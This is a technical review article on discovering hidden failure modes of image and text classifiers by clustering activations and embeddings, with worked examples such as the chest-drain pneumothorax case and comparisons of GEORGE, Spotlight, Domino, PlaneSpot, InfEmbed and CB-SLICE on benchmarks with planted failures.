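# Finding unknown model failures from structure in activations

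## What an unknown failure mode is, and why activations might show it

An unknown failure mode is a kind of input on which a trained model repeatedly goes wrong without its developers knowing. Developers mostly judge models by behavioural tests, which check only the outputs on chosen inputs and so expose a weakness only if those inputs happen to cover it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also examined activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it processes an input. If the inputs a model handles badly form a pattern in the activations, such as a cluster or a few outliers, an auditor might find the failure without having guessed it in advance. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, especially medical ones.

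The standard example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who is already being treated. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing), was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for drained cases and 0.77 for undrained cases.

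The classifier evidently used the drain as a sign of the disease. Since 80% of the test pneumothoraces had a drain, the reported performance mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives the condition threatens. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports the same pattern in a separate group of patients. CheXNet, the published system that the 2019 classifier reproduces, did poorly on pneumothoraces without drains and better as the share with drains rose.

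Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term hidden stratification for the general problem, in which a class contains unlabelled subsets and the average conceals how the model does on them. The problem persists in models newer than those of 2019. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it in systems that take images and text together, which perform poorly on entire diagnoses. According to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), language model providers typically discover the full range of failures only after deployment, as users make more and more unusual requests.

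### Slices, gaps and coherence

A slice is a set of inputs that share an attribute, such as "collapsed lung, no drain". An error slice, also called a "blindspot" in some papers, is a slice on which the model does much worse than on other inputs. A systematic error is a failure that recurs across such a slice, as opposed to scattered mistakes. *ProbeLLM* (2026) similarly distinguishes a language model's failure case (one input, one wrong output) from a failure mode (a recurring pattern across related inputs). In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is poor at identifying toxic comments about one demographic group.

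The performance gap of a slice S is a subtraction:

$$\text{gap}(S) = \text{accuracy on all the data} - \text{accuracy on } S$$

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 drained and 200 undrained, and a model detects 760 of the drained ones (95%) and 120 of the undrained ones (60%). Its overall accuracy is 88%, so the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on the undrained slice is 28 points. Some authors instead compare a slice with everything outside it, which gives 95 − 60 = 35 points. If the slice makes up a share p of the data, the first gap is (1 − p) times the second, or 0.8 × 35 = 28 points. The slice lowers overall accuracy by only p times the second gap, or 7 points. If undrained lungs made up 1% of the test set, overall accuracy would be 94.65%, too close to 95% for anyone to notice the failure.

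How much worse counts as "markedly" is a choice. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method for grouping a model's errors, leaves the threshold to the application and uses ten points of accuracy in its experiments.

A slice needs coherence as well as a large gap. Coherence is the degree to which the members of a slice fit one description that a person can understand. Without it, nobody can gather more examples or warn a doctor what to watch for. A large gap is not enough because anyone can produce one by collecting mistakes. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a random sample of misclassified images has a high error rate and may fit no single description. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) add in *CB-SLICE* that some clusters of errors reflect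 noise rather than a systematic fault.

### Three common causes

Models do worse on rare subgroups, meaning those that make up a small share of their class. Training minimises the average error, and errors on a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data barely change that average. In a hip-fracture dataset that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues relabelled, the model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of all fractures.

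The chest-drain case is an example of spurious correlation. A spurious feature goes with the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means, and a model that relies on it fails when one occurs without the other. Here, the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without drains and wrongly reports them in patients who have drains but no collapsed lung. *Domino* lists several more examples, including melanoma detectors that rely on the ink dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles. The ordinary correlation coefficient between the label and the feature measures the strength of the link.

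A mislabelled subgroup is a kind of input that the people or programs writing the labels got wrong more often than others, so the model learned their errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found one in a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". In that set, 92% of fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were. The trained model's AUROC was 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, against 0.91 overall. If the test labels are as bad as the training labels, errors in the test labels cause part of the gap.

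Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) deliberately reproduced all three causes in chest X-ray classifiers in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*. They cut side views to 2% of the scans showing an enlarged heart, induced a correlation of 0.7 between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung, and flipped the labels of 30% of the abnormal frontal scans. There are other causes too. For example, some subgroups are hard because they look like another class, and relabelling or rebalancing won't fix that.

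### What activations hold

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. This list, called the activation vector, can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most methods for classifiers use the layer just before the output, because the final step computes the answer from that layer's vector alone. Two inputs with the same vector there must get the same answer, and two with nearby vectors will usually get similar ones. Training also pulls together the vectors of inputs that need the same answer. In a classifier trained long enough, the vectors for each class converge almost to a single point.

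A network's activations can retain distinctions that its training labels leave out. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They trained a network on only the five merged labels, then split the activation vectors of each pair into two clusters. A simple classifier trained on the clusters scored over 93% on the original ten categories, about the same as a network trained on all ten.

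*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) also gives an argument in principle. If drained and undrained collapsed lungs had the same distribution of vectors, the final step would err equally often on both. So a difference in error rates implies that the distributions differ, and a larger difference in error rates raises the minimum amount by which they must differ. In the example above, the 35-point gap means that the two distributions are at least 0.35 apart in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

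This does not guarantee that activations show more than the output scores do, because the separation may lie entirely along the direction that the final step uses to reach its answer. Whether they show more has to be tested, and sometimes they do. Sohoni and colleagues found that a skin-lesion classifier separated benign images with a brightly coloured patch from those without, though the labels never mentioned patches. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means, a basic clustering algorithm, on the vectors of the collapsed-lung images. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error one. The same procedure barely separated the bone and joint X-rays by degenerative disease, which appeared in 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

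A model that ignores a distinction may not represent it, which is the obvious reason activations sometimes show nothing. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on natural groupings instead of arbitrary ones, the activations did not separate bicycles from motorcycles or crabs from lobsters. One network design, VGG, showed no fine structure even with the arbitrary pairs. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, likewise found natural subclasses much harder to recover than unrelated ones grouped together. They also found that retraining the same network gave clusters of similar quality but with very different members, which is a reason for caution in interpreting a single clustering. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why subclasses can be hard to recover: in a simplified network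 trained on coarse labels, the features specific to a subclass end up vanishingly weak.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) make this point about image quality in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*. They argue that training pushes a network to ignore nuisances such as scanner noise, so its activations may suppress the variation that causes the errors. This does not contradict Sohoni's argument. The errors still affect the activations, but the effect may only be that a sick lung's activations lie among those of healthy lungs, with nothing to distinguish them.

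### Three claims that need different evidence

The literature often conflates three claims about what structure can do. The most modest is that it helps to group errors that a labelled test set has already exposed. The auditor knows which inputs the model got wrong but not what they have in common. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used this approach on classifiers for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. They clustered the activations and compared images from the clusters where the model performed best and worst. Heart-monitor cables seemed to explain the difference, so they labelled samples to check. Among patients without the disease, cables appeared in 95% of the sampled images from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, the figures were 50% and 99%. Nobody had reported this pattern before, and it is what one would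 expect if the model treated cables as a sign of disease.

Another approach is to look for structure without using errors, then test whether the model does worse on the groups found. Halimi and colleagues did this with the images themselves instead of activations. They summarised how each X-ray divides between coarse shading and fine detail, clustered the summaries, and measured AUROC in each cluster. AUROC varied more across the clusters than across random groups of the same size and label mix, at times nearly twice as much. It was often much lower than average for images with unusual profiles, but higher for two diseases in one hospital's data, so an unusual profile indicated that performance would differ but not in which direction.

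The strongest claim is that structure in activations can warn of behaviour that no available test yet shows. Sohoni's argument doesn't support this claim, because it infers separation from a known performance gap and doesn't establish the reverse. Yang and colleagues observed clear separation between subclasses that the model handled equally well. A cluster alone is therefore not evidence of a fault, and a warning based on one is credible only once the predicted failure is observed.

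The word "unsupervised" obscures these differences. In this field it usually means that nobody named the attributes to check in advance, and many methods described this way still use class labels and errors. Olesen and colleagues speak of unsupervised discovery, but they cluster diseased and healthy patients separately and rank the clusters by how far the model's confidence differs from the true label. *Domino* uses both labels and predictions in the clustering itself. *CB-SLICE* starts from only the misclassified examples, so like the other two it could not run on unlabelled inputs.

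### Measuring a discovery method

To score a slice discovery method, meaning an algorithm that proposes error slices without being told which attributes to check, one needs the right answer. Natural failures, which arise in ordinary training, seldom come with one. Researchers therefore build planted failures into models on purpose. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, trained a necktie detector on celebrity photographs selected so that neckties and eyeglasses went together. The post gives the share of people without ties whom the model correctly cleared as 99.1% overall and 51.9% among those wearing glasses. (The code printed beside the second figure computes the share it got wrong, which would make the right number 48.1%. The failure is plain either way.)

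Precision is the share of what a method reports that is correct. For a reported slice R and a true error slice T,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|R \cap T|}{|R|}$$

Precision is often measured as precision-at-10, the share of a reported slice's ten most typical members that belong to the true slice. The discovery rate is the share of the model's true error slices that the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of reported slices that match no true one. Plumb and colleagues count a reported slice as a match when its precision passes a set threshold, and count a true slice as found when its matching reports together cover enough of it. Suppose a model has four true error slices and a method reports ten slices, six of which match. If those six are all pieces of the same two true slices and together cover both well, the discovery rate is 50% and the false discovery rate is 40%.

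The false discovery rate is the hardest of these to obtain because it requires a complete list of the model's true error slices. Without one, a report that matches nothing planted might be a false alarm or a natural failure that nobody knew about. Plumb and colleagues gave up realism to get such a list. They trained models on synthetic pictures of simple shapes with chosen slices mislabelled, then checked that the models were about 99% accurate outside those slices and almost always wrong inside them.

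Eyuboglu and colleagues used planted failures to compare what a classifier's own activations reveal with what embeddings (vectors that represent an input) from separately trained models reveal. On natural photographs, the classifier's activations scored nearly 15 points lower in mean precision-at-10. The gap was much smaller when a spurious correlation caused the failure. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them, but it need not represent a rare subgroup that it never learned to recognise.

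## Clustering activations to group a model's errors

Slice discovery methods mostly follow one pipeline. They embed every input in a labelled test set, reduce the embeddings' dimensions, cluster them using some information about the model's errors, rank the clusters, and name the top ones. Four methods from 2020 to 2022 established the main options at each step. Sohoni and colleagues built GEORGE to find neglected subclasses and retrain the model to do better on them. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) introduced a search for regions of the activation space where a model does badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, and Plumb and colleagues published PlaneSpot together with SpotCheck, a set of synthetic pictures of shapes with planted failures.

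| Step | GEORGE | Spotlight | Domino | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The model's own activations | The model's own activations | CLIP, an outside model | The model's own activations |
| Reduction | UMAP, to at most two dimensions | None | PCA, to 128 dimensions | scvis, to two dimensions |
| Grouping | Clusters within each class | One region at a time, across classes | Clusters across classes | Clusters within each class |
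| Knowledge of errors | Optional, through distance from the decision boundary | Loss on each input | Label and prediction for each input | Confidence in the true class |
| Ranking | Accuracy | Order in which the search finds them | Mismatch between labels and predictions | Error rate times number of errors |
| Naming | A person | A person | The closest phrase in a list | A person |

### Reducing dimensions

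ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 activations per image in the layer before its output. Fitting clusters in that many dimensions takes a lot of data. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster with its own centre and spread along each dimension has 1,024 numbers to estimate, compared with four in two dimensions, and the 50 images in a rare slice are too few to estimate them reliably.

PCA reduces dimensions by keeping the directions along which the data vary most. UMAP and scvis instead use nonlinear mappings that are designed to keep neighbouring points together. Biologists developed scvis to identify cell types, and Plumb and colleagues chose it because a rare cell type, like an error slice, may be a small group of points in a high-dimensional space.

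The choice of reduction method and number of dimensions matters a good deal. On 50 SpotCheck models, PlaneSpot found 85% of the planted slices with a two-dimensional scvis map, 86% with four dimensions, 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. With a two-dimensional PCA map, it found 70%.

A two-dimensional map could also hide a slice by placing it on top of another. Plumb and colleagues checked whether this explained the failures PlaneSpot missed, which it had often merged into a single cluster. In eight of the ten models with the worst merging, a person could easily see on the map that the true slices were separate, so the clustering step caused the merging.

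### Clustering with knowledge of the errors

GEORGE stays closest to ordinary clustering. It takes one class at a time, say all benign skin lesions, and groups their activations. Sohoni and colleagues first tried two standard algorithms, k-means and Gaussian mixtures, and saw that both often missed small clusters even when these stood well apart. That is a serious flaw when the target is a rare subgroup. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

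$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A value near 1 means that the point fits well in its cluster. GEORGE then deliberately splits the data into too many clusters and keeps only the extra clusters that are distinct groups. It can optionally take the model's errors into account by using the part of the activation vector perpendicular to the decision boundary, which measures how far an input lies on the right or wrong side.

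On the skin-lesion images, GEORGE separated the benign lesions with a coloured patch from those without a patch, and in 70% of runs it also split the group without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with fewer than 7% in every other cluster. The classifier's AUROC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsied lesions, which doctors had also found hard.

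Spotlight works in the opposite direction and starts from the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Spotlight places a soft-edged sphere in the activation space, with centre μ and a size set by τ, and gives each input a weight that falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge:

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\ 0\right)$$

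It then moves and resizes the sphere to make the weighted average loss as high as possible:

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \sum_i \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

Here x_i is the activation vector of input i and ℓ_i is its loss. Without the minimum size S, the sphere would shrink to the single input with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues tried minimum sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. They saw no common theme in the smallest regions and found the largest too inclusive, so they chose 2% for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, Spotlight lowers the losses of the inputs it has already covered and searches again.

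Because Spotlight ignores class boundaries, it can find confusions that involve many classes. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, it returned one region of assorted tools and another of assorted dogs. GEORGE's clustering failed there because each class had only 50 images to split. d'Eon and colleagues also ran Spotlight on a classifier that judges whether product reviews are positive or negative. The first region held Spanish reviews, which the model, trained only on English, consistently classed as negative. Listing the reviews with the highest losses would not have revealed this, because almost all of them were mislabelled, for example scathing reviews with four- or five-star ratings.

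The loss cannot tell one kind of mistake from another. A healthy lung that a model calls collapsed and a collapsed lung that it calls healthy may have exactly the same loss. Domino therefore feeds the label and the prediction into the clustering separately. It assumes that each input belongs to one of several hidden clusters, and that each cluster S_j has a share of the data, a Gaussian distribution of embeddings, and its own probabilities for each label and each prediction. It looks for the clusters that make the data most likely, by maximising

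$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where z_i is the embedding of input i, y_i its label and ŷ_i the model's prediction. The algorithm alternates between two steps: it works out how probably each input belongs to each cluster, then re-estimates each cluster from its members. The weight γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding.

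Suppose an X-ray's embedding gives cluster A a weight of 0.6 and cluster B a weight of 0.4. The model's prediction for the X-ray has probability 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B, and everything else is equal. With γ = 0, the prediction is ignored, and the X-ray has a 60% probability of belonging to A. With γ = 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B, so B becomes slightly more likely, at 52%. With γ = 10, the prediction's probabilities are raised to the tenth power. The products become 0.6 × 0.5¹⁰ and 0.4 × 0.8¹⁰, and the probability of B rises to about 99%.

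A high γ yields clusters whose members share one type of error, such as false alarms, but may share nothing else. As γ grows, the embedding matters less, and the clusters become the cells of a confusion matrix, the table that sorts inputs by true label and predicted label. A cluster of all the false alarms has a very high error rate, but it doesn't help explain what causes them. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10 and advise lowering it when the clusters look incoherent and raising it when the model performs well on them.

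That setting is less extreme than the example suggests, because a real embedding has many dimensions and their small effects multiply. If each of 128 dimensions favours A by 10%, together they favour it by about 200,000 to one. Eyuboglu and colleagues had tried the simpler approach of adding each input's loss to its embedding as one more number. It often failed to find the error slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss.

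PlaneSpot reduces the activations to two dimensions so that they don't drown out the model's confidence. It takes one class at a time, scales the two coordinates to run from 0 to 1, and adds a third coordinate equal to the model's confidence in the true class times a weight w. It then clusters the inputs on these three coordinates with a Gaussian mixture, choosing the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes each extra parameter. Because all the inputs share a true class, low confidence can only mean that the model missed the class or nearly did, and no false positives for that class get mixed into the clusters.

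Both weights need tuning. On 20 SpotCheck models set aside for tuning, Plumb and colleagues found that PlaneSpot recovered 57% of the planted slices with w = 0 and 95% with w = 0.025. Domino recovered 48% with γ = 5, 72% with γ = 10 and 60% with γ = 20. The best value also depends on the kind of failure. When Eyuboglu and colleagues planted spurious correlations in classifiers of natural photographs, sorting the inputs by confusion matrix alone beat their mixture model. If glasses and neckties go together in the training data, many of the people the model wrongly labels as wearing a tie will be wearing glasses, so the false positives already form the slice. An auditor looking for unknown failures has no planted slices to tune the weights on.

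### Ranking the clusters

Clustering the whole dataset also produces clusters that the model handles well, so a method needs a rule for which to show first. Domino fits 25 clusters and ranks them by how much the distribution of labels in each cluster differs from the distribution of the model's predictions. If 90% of a cluster's lungs are collapsed but the model predicts that 30% are, the mismatch is 0.6 for "collapsed" plus 0.6 for "healthy", or 1.2. Errors in opposite directions cancel under this rule, so a cluster that is half healthy and half collapsed scores zero even if the model misdiagnoses every lung. The ranking therefore works only if γ is high enough to put the two types of error in separate clusters.

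PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 10 inputs that are all wrong scores 1.0 × 10 = 10, just ahead of a cluster of 100 inputs with 30 errors, which scores 0.3 × 30 = 9. This rule keeps tiny clusters from crowding out large ones with a moderate error rate. Spotlight needs no separate ranking because it looks for the worst region first.

All these rules favour clusters that happen to contain many errors in the test set, so an auditor has to check a cluster on fresh data before trusting its error rate.

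### Naming a slice

With GEORGE, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, a person looks at typical members of a cluster and guesses what they share. This works for photographs. For the product reviews, d'Eon and colleagues found reading the texts too hard, so they listed the words that were unusually common in each region. The list for the first region included "que", "como" and "las", which showed that the region contained Spanish reviews.

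Domino automates the step. For natural photographs, it uses CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to place an image and its caption close together, so phrases and images share one embedding space. Domino averages the embeddings of a slice's members and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then compares the result with the embedding of every phrase in a prepared list and returns the closest phrase. Without the subtraction, Domino would probably name a slice of unusual dogs "dog". For ImageNet, the phrases are "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues drew about 160,000 phrases from doctors' reports.

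The name of the planted slice, or a dictionary synonym, ranked first for 34.7% of slices planted as rare subgroups, 41.0% of those planted as spurious correlations, and 39.0% of those planted through wrong labels. It ranked in the top ten for 57.4%, 55.4%, and 48.7%, respectively. This is far better than guessing among thousands of candidate phrases, but an auditor who reads only the top phrase will miss the true name about three times in five.

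A plausible name can also mislead. Plumb and colleagues point to a published Domino example in which the model failed on people wearing glasses, but the images returned all showed men wearing glasses. A reader might wrongly conclude that the model was biased by gender. Konforti and colleagues object more generally that the name comes from a second model, which has its own biases and no connection to how the first model reached its answer. When they applied Domino's naming to a group of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men, it returned the explanation "man".

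### The model's own activations or an outside embedding

The embedding determines which inputs count as similar, and the evidence on which one to use appears to conflict. On natural photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues compared a classifier's own activations with embeddings from CLIP and from BiT, an image model trained on a very large collection of photographs. The classifier's own activations trailed by nearly 15 points. Results on chest X-rays were similar for rare and mislabelled subgroups, where the classifier's own activations came last, but they were competitive for correlations.

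Plumb and colleagues found an advantage for the model's own activations on SpotCheck's synthetic shapes. They varied the attributes that defined the planted slices, such as texture or the presence of a circle. Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which use the model's own activations, were less sensitive to these changes than Domino and Barlow, an earlier method that also relies on an outside model. When they ran Domino with the classifier's own activations in place of CLIP and changed nothing else, the share of planted slices it found rose from 64% to 80%.

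Separating average performance from consistency resolves part of the conflict, because an embedding can score lower on average and still vary less from one attribute to the next. CLIP's training on captions fixes in advance which images its embedding places close together, so it will work well for some attributes and badly for others, whatever the classifier's fault is. The classifier's activations depend instead on what that classifier learned to respond to.

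The images also differ. Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP, trained on pictures from the web, represents ordinary photographs better than synthetic shapes such as striped squares and orange rectangles. Their results are consistent with this. Domino found fewer slices than Spotlight on the synthetic shapes but more on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

How the researchers planted the failures probably matters too. SpotCheck's models fail almost completely inside a planted slice and hardly ever outside it, so by Sohoni and colleagues' argument, the activations of the two groups must be almost completely separate. The ten-point threshold that Eyuboglu and colleagues used guarantees a separation of only 0.1, where 1 is complete. They also mislabelled at most 30% of a slice, whereas SpotCheck mislabels all of it. When Plumb and colleagues tried the 30% rate on their shapes, only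 5 of 50 models learned the intended failures. A model's activations are thus a good guide to attributes that change its behaviour drastically, but a poor one to attributes that have little effect on it.

Whether GEORGE does better with the model's own activations or with a general-purpose embedding depends on the dataset. One test used a classifier that separates blond from non-blond celebrities and does badly on blond men, who make up 6% of blond faces. Clustering the classifier's own activations gave a group that caught 88% of the blond men but included so many women that only 14% of its members were men. With general-purpose BiT embeddings, that share was 93%. On the three other datasets, GEORGE did better with the model's own activations. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that those activations hold task-specific information that a general-purpose embedding lacks.

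Activations can contain information about a failure even when clustering them doesn't reveal it. When Plumb and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of a classifier's own activations for the same celebrity photographs, blond men were clearly visible as an area of low confidence. They found other known failures the same way, though some appeared as a small cluster or an odd shape that a standard clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return.

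Methods that ignore class labels can miss errors caused by spurious correlations. d'Eon and colleagues warn of this using the example of Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds in which 95% of each kind appear against the matching background. A model can score well by recognising the background, and its activations may then represent little else. In that case, a land bird photographed over water will sit among the many water birds that the model classifies correctly, so no region has a high average loss. Clustering within each class avoids this problem, because the activations of land birds over water differ from those of other land birds. In a comparison by Konforti and colleagues using ordinary classifiers, Spotlight's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds was 0.05, against 0.34 for GEORGE and 0.53 for Domino.

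Practical limits often determine the choice of method. Domino needs only predictions from the model being audited, so an auditor can run it on a system available only through an online service. It also needs an outside model that suits the data. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, and Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train their own replacements on tens of thousands of X-rays paired with reports. Since Domino doesn't use the classifier's activations, its successes show that structure in some embedding helps to group known errors, but they aren't evidence that structure in the classifier's own activations does.

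### Clustering by influence

Similar-looking inputs can go wrong for different reasons, and different-looking ones for the same reason. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore define coherence by cause. The errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason", where the reason is the set of training examples that pushed the model towards them. Their method, InfEmbed, relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test input z would change if one removed a training example z′ and retrained:

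$$I(z',z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Each gradient ∇L measures how the loss on one example responds to small changes in the model's parameters θ, and the matrix H measures how sharply the overall loss curves around the trained model. Two examples influence each other strongly if the same parameter changes affect the loss on both.

A test input thus has one influence score for every training example, and two errors have the same cause if their lists of scores match. With hundreds of thousands of training examples, the lists are too long to cluster. InfEmbed uses an approximation of H to compress each list to a vector of about 100 numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two examples' vectors gives the influence of one on the other. It then clusters these vectors with k-means.

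If one considers only the final layer and leaves out H, the similarity of two inputs becomes

$$(y-p)^{\top}(y'-p')\;\times\; x^{\top}x'$$

where x is the activation vector, y the true label written as ones and zeros, and p the model's predicted probabilities. The second factor compares activations, as GEORGE and Spotlight do. The first compares errors. Suppose a model gives a collapsed lung a 10% chance of being collapsed, so that y − p is (0.9, −0.9). Compared with another collapsed lung that it rates at 20%, the first factor is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. Compared with a collapsed lung that it correctly rates at 90%, the factor is only 0.18, and compared with a healthy lung that it rates 90% likely to be collapsed, it is −1.62. Misses group with misses and repel false alarms, which is the effect Domino gets from γ, but here no weight needs tuning.

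InfEmbed also helps explain each slice by listing the training examples that most harm the model's performance on it, which Wang and colleagues call the slice's opponents. In an ImageNet classifier, one slice mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, a pairing an auditor would be unlikely to test. Its strongest opponents all showed clock hands, which look a little like thin snakes. In another test, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one of five age groups. InfEmbed found the resulting errors on unaltered X-rays, and about 80% of the opponents were altered training images.

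A news classifier made 475 mistakes on 7,600 stories, which InfEmbed divided into 25 slices. Nine of the slices contained more than 90% of the mistakes. Those nine held 452 stories, and the model got only 3% of them right. In one slice, the model classified all 45 business stories as world news, and Wang and colleagues suggest that country names misled it. In another, it classified technology stories as business, and many of those stories looked mislabelled.

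The near-zero accuracy in these slices is partly a result of the clustering method. A confident correct answer has almost no gradient, so the clustering tends to leave it out even when the story is otherwise like the others. The model may well correctly classify most business stories that mention a country.

On Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmark, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and planted cause. But it requires more than Domino does: access to the model's parameters and training data, and hundreds of passes to approximate H, often for only some of the layers. It also finds only errors that the test set contains, and a person must still work out which feature of the opponents caused them.

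### Clustering concept predictions

CB-SLICE (Konforti et al., 2026) takes its explanations from the model's own reasoning. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Every error must therefore come from a wrong concept prediction or from a wrong class prediction based on correct concepts.

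CB-SLICE first picks out the concepts most likely to cause errors. For each misclassified input it sets each concept in turn to "absent" and to "present" and measures how far the predicted class probabilities move:

$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y)$$

Here ĉ_i is the predicted probability of concept i, ŷ the original class probabilities, and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. CB-SLICE averages the scores within each class and keeps the highest. The score is large for concepts that affect the model's answer and that the model is unsure about. A concept that the model gets wrong with near certainty gets a low score, because the formula gives almost no weight to the change that would correct it.

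Next, CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified inputs by the model's predictions for the chosen concepts, again with a Gaussian mixture. Two extra terms in the objective favor clusters whose members share both true and predicted concept values, so that the model makes the same concept mistakes within a cluster.

In its last step, CB-SLICE explains each cluster by changing one concept at a time and recording how much an input's cluster membership shifts. The concepts that shift it most become the cluster's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as right or wrong. In a test where the model had to add two handwritten digits, one cluster's keywords showed that the model was reading a 3 on the right as a 2 and so answering 5 instead of 6. In other clusters every keyword was correct, which suggests that the inputs share a rare combination of concepts. In the celebrity data, one cluster contained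 blond men without big noses, who made up about 1.5% of men, while blond women without big noses made up about 22% of women.

Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE has a higher precision-at-10 than Domino, GEORGE and Spotlight in almost every comparison on concept bottleneck models. CB-SLICE needs training data labelled with every relevant concept. In all four benchmarks, the list of concepts included the attributes that defined the planted slices, which gave CB-SLICE an advantage. For Waterbirds, the list contained 112 concepts describing the birds and also the background. An auditor looking for an unknown failure cannot be sure that the list includes the relevant concept. If nobody thought to list chest drains, for example, CB-SLICE could not give "no drain" as the reason a model missed a collapsed lung.

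## How often discovered slices prove real

Any clustering that takes a model's errors into account will return some clusters full of errors, even if the model has no systematic fault, so researchers have to test whether the slices are real. Tests with planted failures mostly measure how many of those failures a method finds, while studies of natural failures mostly measure how many of the reported slices are real.

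### Failures planted in real data

The largest test is the benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues built for Domino. It has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and a planted slice on which the classifier is at least ten accuracy points worse than on other inputs. The inputs are photographs in 984 settings, chest X-rays in 221, and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) in 30. The planted cause of the lower accuracy is a spurious correlation in 706 settings, wrong labels in 327, and a rare subgroup in 202.

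Each method forms its slices on one part of the data and then sorts a separate test set into them. A method succeeds if it reports a slice whose precision for the planted slice exceeds a threshold. Domino succeeded in 36% of the settings, or about 445. Earlier methods succeeded in no more than 23% according to the paper's introduction, or 24% based on the 12-point improvement reported in its abstract. The paper's definition of success doesn't specify the threshold, so the 36% is hard to compare with results from other benchmarks.

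The score depends only on the reported slice that best matches the planted one, so a method that returns one right slice and nine wrong ones scores the same as a method that returns only the right one.

The score may also be too low, because a classifier trained on real photographs probably has natural failures too, and a method gets no credit for finding those. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran a second test with simulated predictions, which were right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% or 80% of the time outside it, with the outside errors scattered at random. Domino often scored higher on this test, with a mean precision-at-10 of 0.57 on photographs, 0.77 on X-rays and 0.70 on EEGs. Natural failures in the trained classifiers could explain the difference, but so could the simulated accuracy gaps of 35 to 40 points, which were larger than those of many trained classifiers.

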